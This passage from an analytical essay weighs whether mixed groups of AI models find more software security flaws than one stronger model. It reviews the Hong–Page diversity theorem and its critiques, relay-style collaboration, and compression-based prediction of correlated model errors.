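The 38 flaws that were each found by only one configuration are weaker evidence of special abilities than they may seem. Suppose every configuration had the same 2% chance of finding a certain flaw in each run. There would be a 37% chance that exactly one of the 48 runs found it, and the flaw would look like that configuration's speciality. Some of the 38 were probably found by only one configuration because of chance.

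The study also doesn't show whether a developer should buy several cheap models or one better model. At the listed rates, two runs each of Luna, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash would cost about $100 in total, half as much as GLM-5.3's two runs. Each of the three found about 130 flaws alone, so their findings would need to differ only modestly for their combined total to pass 160. But Galea Curmi and Wilde give a combined total only for all 24 configurations, not for small groups at equal cost.

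Models had found some of the flaws they seemed to miss, but discarded them after the search. The scanner had each model recheck its own reports, and in the 24 audited runs, the models kept 3,979 confirmed security flaws and ordinary bugs but threw out 455 others that they didn't report elsewhere in the same run. Having a different model do the rechecking might recover some of those 455 without more searching.

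A developer can also get some variety by changing what a single model reads. In a second experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models a map of which functions call one another. The map shifted their search from simple leaks of secrets in log files toward flaws that depend on how data moves through the program. Better instructions also mattered, raising GLM-5.1's average from 30.5 flaws to 71.5 without the map, but GPT-5.5's only from 80 to 86.5. A weak result can reflect poor instructions as much as a lack of ability.

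### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known theoretical case for mixed groups is Hong and Page's (2004) *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem-solvers that look for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. In one version, each solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 20. It moves forward by one of these steps whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. The solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

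Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 93.5 out of 100, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 96.1. Hong and Page explain that the best solvers resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

They also proved a theorem about groups of this kind, which needs four conditions:

1. No solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
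3. From any solution except the best one, at least one solver can make an improvement.
4. One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

Suppose someone draws a large number of solvers at random, with unlimited copies of each kind available. By the theorem, for suitable numbers, a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers drawn. This is because a large enough random group contains every kind of solver, so by the third condition it never gets stuck short of the best solution. If enough solvers are drawn, the group of the best consists only of copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets stuck.

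Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that this makes the theorem trivial. In Thompson's example with six kinds of solver, 50 random picks will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best 50 out of 10,000 picks will almost certainly be 50 copies of one kind. The "diverse" group wins because it contains the best solver as well as the other five kinds. Thompson also showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it must also assume that no two solutions have the same value.

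Thompson also criticized the simulation. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. Another reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects Thompson's mathematical criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable.

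Thompson's published example supports Singer's point about measurement. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' steps position by position, so it treats the same three steps in a different order as completely different. Such solvers get stuck in the same places, and Thompson's ten best solvers include one such pair. By this measure, the random group was only slightly more diverse than the best group (131 against 120). But the ten best solvers used only ten different step sizes, while the ten random ones used 19 of the possible 20. A group stops only when none of its step sizes leads higher, so this difference explains the result much better. Measuring the variety of attacks by their wording can similarly count attacks as different when they exploit the same flaw.

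Thompson's criticism of the theorem itself is convincing. With unlimited copies, the theorem compares a group that has every ability with one that has a single ability. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, agrees with Thompson and proves that ability beats diversity once copies are excluded and some other assumptions change.

The simulation is more relevant to flaw-finding, but its solvers were nearly equal in ability. In one run with steps of up to 12, the best solver averaged 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The simulation is therefore little guide to searchers that differ as widely as the attackers Panfilov and colleagues tested. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, also concludes that the models aren't reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

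*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) avoids the copies by using a simpler model. Each problem can be solved with some of 20 skills, and each member of a two-person team has a certain chance of success with each skill. If both members have a 50% chance with the same two skills, the team solves 7.5% of the hardest problems, which can be solved with only one skill. If two weaker members each have a 40% chance with two skills, and share none, they solve 8%. On the easiest problems, which can be solved with any skill, the more able team solves 94% and the more diverse team 87%. In this example, diversity matters more as problems get harder. It matters even more in a security version of the model, where the team must block every line of attack. That version is closer to the situation of a developer who wants to find all the flaws.

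### Working in relay

Scanners in the two vulnerability studies worked separately, unlike Hong and Page's solvers. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had five small models from different developers build on one another's attempts to improve a machine-learning program. In each round, all five started from the best program so far, and each wrote a new version.

On 22 machine-learning competitions, the group of small models usually beat a model with 70 billion parameters. It trailed one with 122 billion by a median of 7.1%, at 75% of the cost. The group did 5.8% better than its strongest member working alone, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the group had written five times as many programs. The group's clearest advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which small model would do best.

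A second task gives more support to the relay. None of the five models working alone could make a piece of low-level code more than 0.01% faster, but together they cut its running time by 8% to 11%. A relay might also help find exploits that need several steps, although neither task involved looking for flaws.

### How shared blind spots cancel the gain

A small example from Romaniega shows the effect of overlap when solvers work in relay. Three solvers try to reach solution D, and the table shows where each one ends up from each starting point.

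| Starting point | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best, with an average result of 0.75, while solvers 2 and 3 both average 0.69. But solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D, while solvers 1 and 3 together do no better than solver 1 alone, because both get stuck at B.

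Overlap matters in the same way when searchers pool separate findings, as in the earlier example of weak and strong attackers. Suppose a program has ten flaws. On each attempt, a strong searcher has a 20% chance of finding each of seven flaws, and a weak searcher has a 20% chance of finding each of five. Neither can find flaws outside its own set. The next table applies the coverage formula to budgets of 10 and 40 attempts to show how much overlap matters at each.

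| Search | Flaws only the weak searcher can find | Expected flaws, 10 attempts | Expected flaws, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong searcher alone | – | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| Attempts split evenly | 0 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Attempts split evenly | 1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Attempts split evenly | 2 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Attempts split evenly | 3 | 7.2 | 9.9 |

The weak searcher is equally good in every row. If it misses every flaw that the strong searcher misses, including it wastes attempts when there are few and gains nothing when there are many. If it can find one flaw that the strong searcher can't, including it makes roughly no difference to the total found at 10 attempts and adds one full flaw at 40. Overlap between the two searchers therefore matters more as the number of attempts grows.

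### Predicting which models will fail together

Running every candidate model on a set of known flaws is the most direct way to measure overlap, but a developer may not have such a set. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to avoid overlap. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier work in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict.

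Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared errors from unrelated text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. For texts x and y, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the length after compression and xy is the two texts joined. If the texts have a similar structure, the second adds little to the compressed length of the first, so the distance is small. Length and letter frequencies also affect this figure. To correct for them, the researchers shuffled the characters in each text, measured the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled texts didn't predict.

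They then tested the models on ten question-answering benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more in structure tended to share fewer wrong answers, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning alone had no clear relationship with shared errors (−0.02). This is another reason to doubt measures of variety that compare only meaning. Such measures also failed to detect repeated strategies in He and colleagues' work on prompt injection.

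When Tieman and Markou used their measure to choose groups of five models, the groups' majority votes were wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. In flaw-finding, one model's success is enough if someone can confirm it, so a closer comparison is the number of questions that all five models got wrong, which fell by only 0.39 per 100. The measure may therefore help a developer choose between models of similar ability and price, but an effect this small wouldn't justify replacing a much stronger model with a more unusual one.
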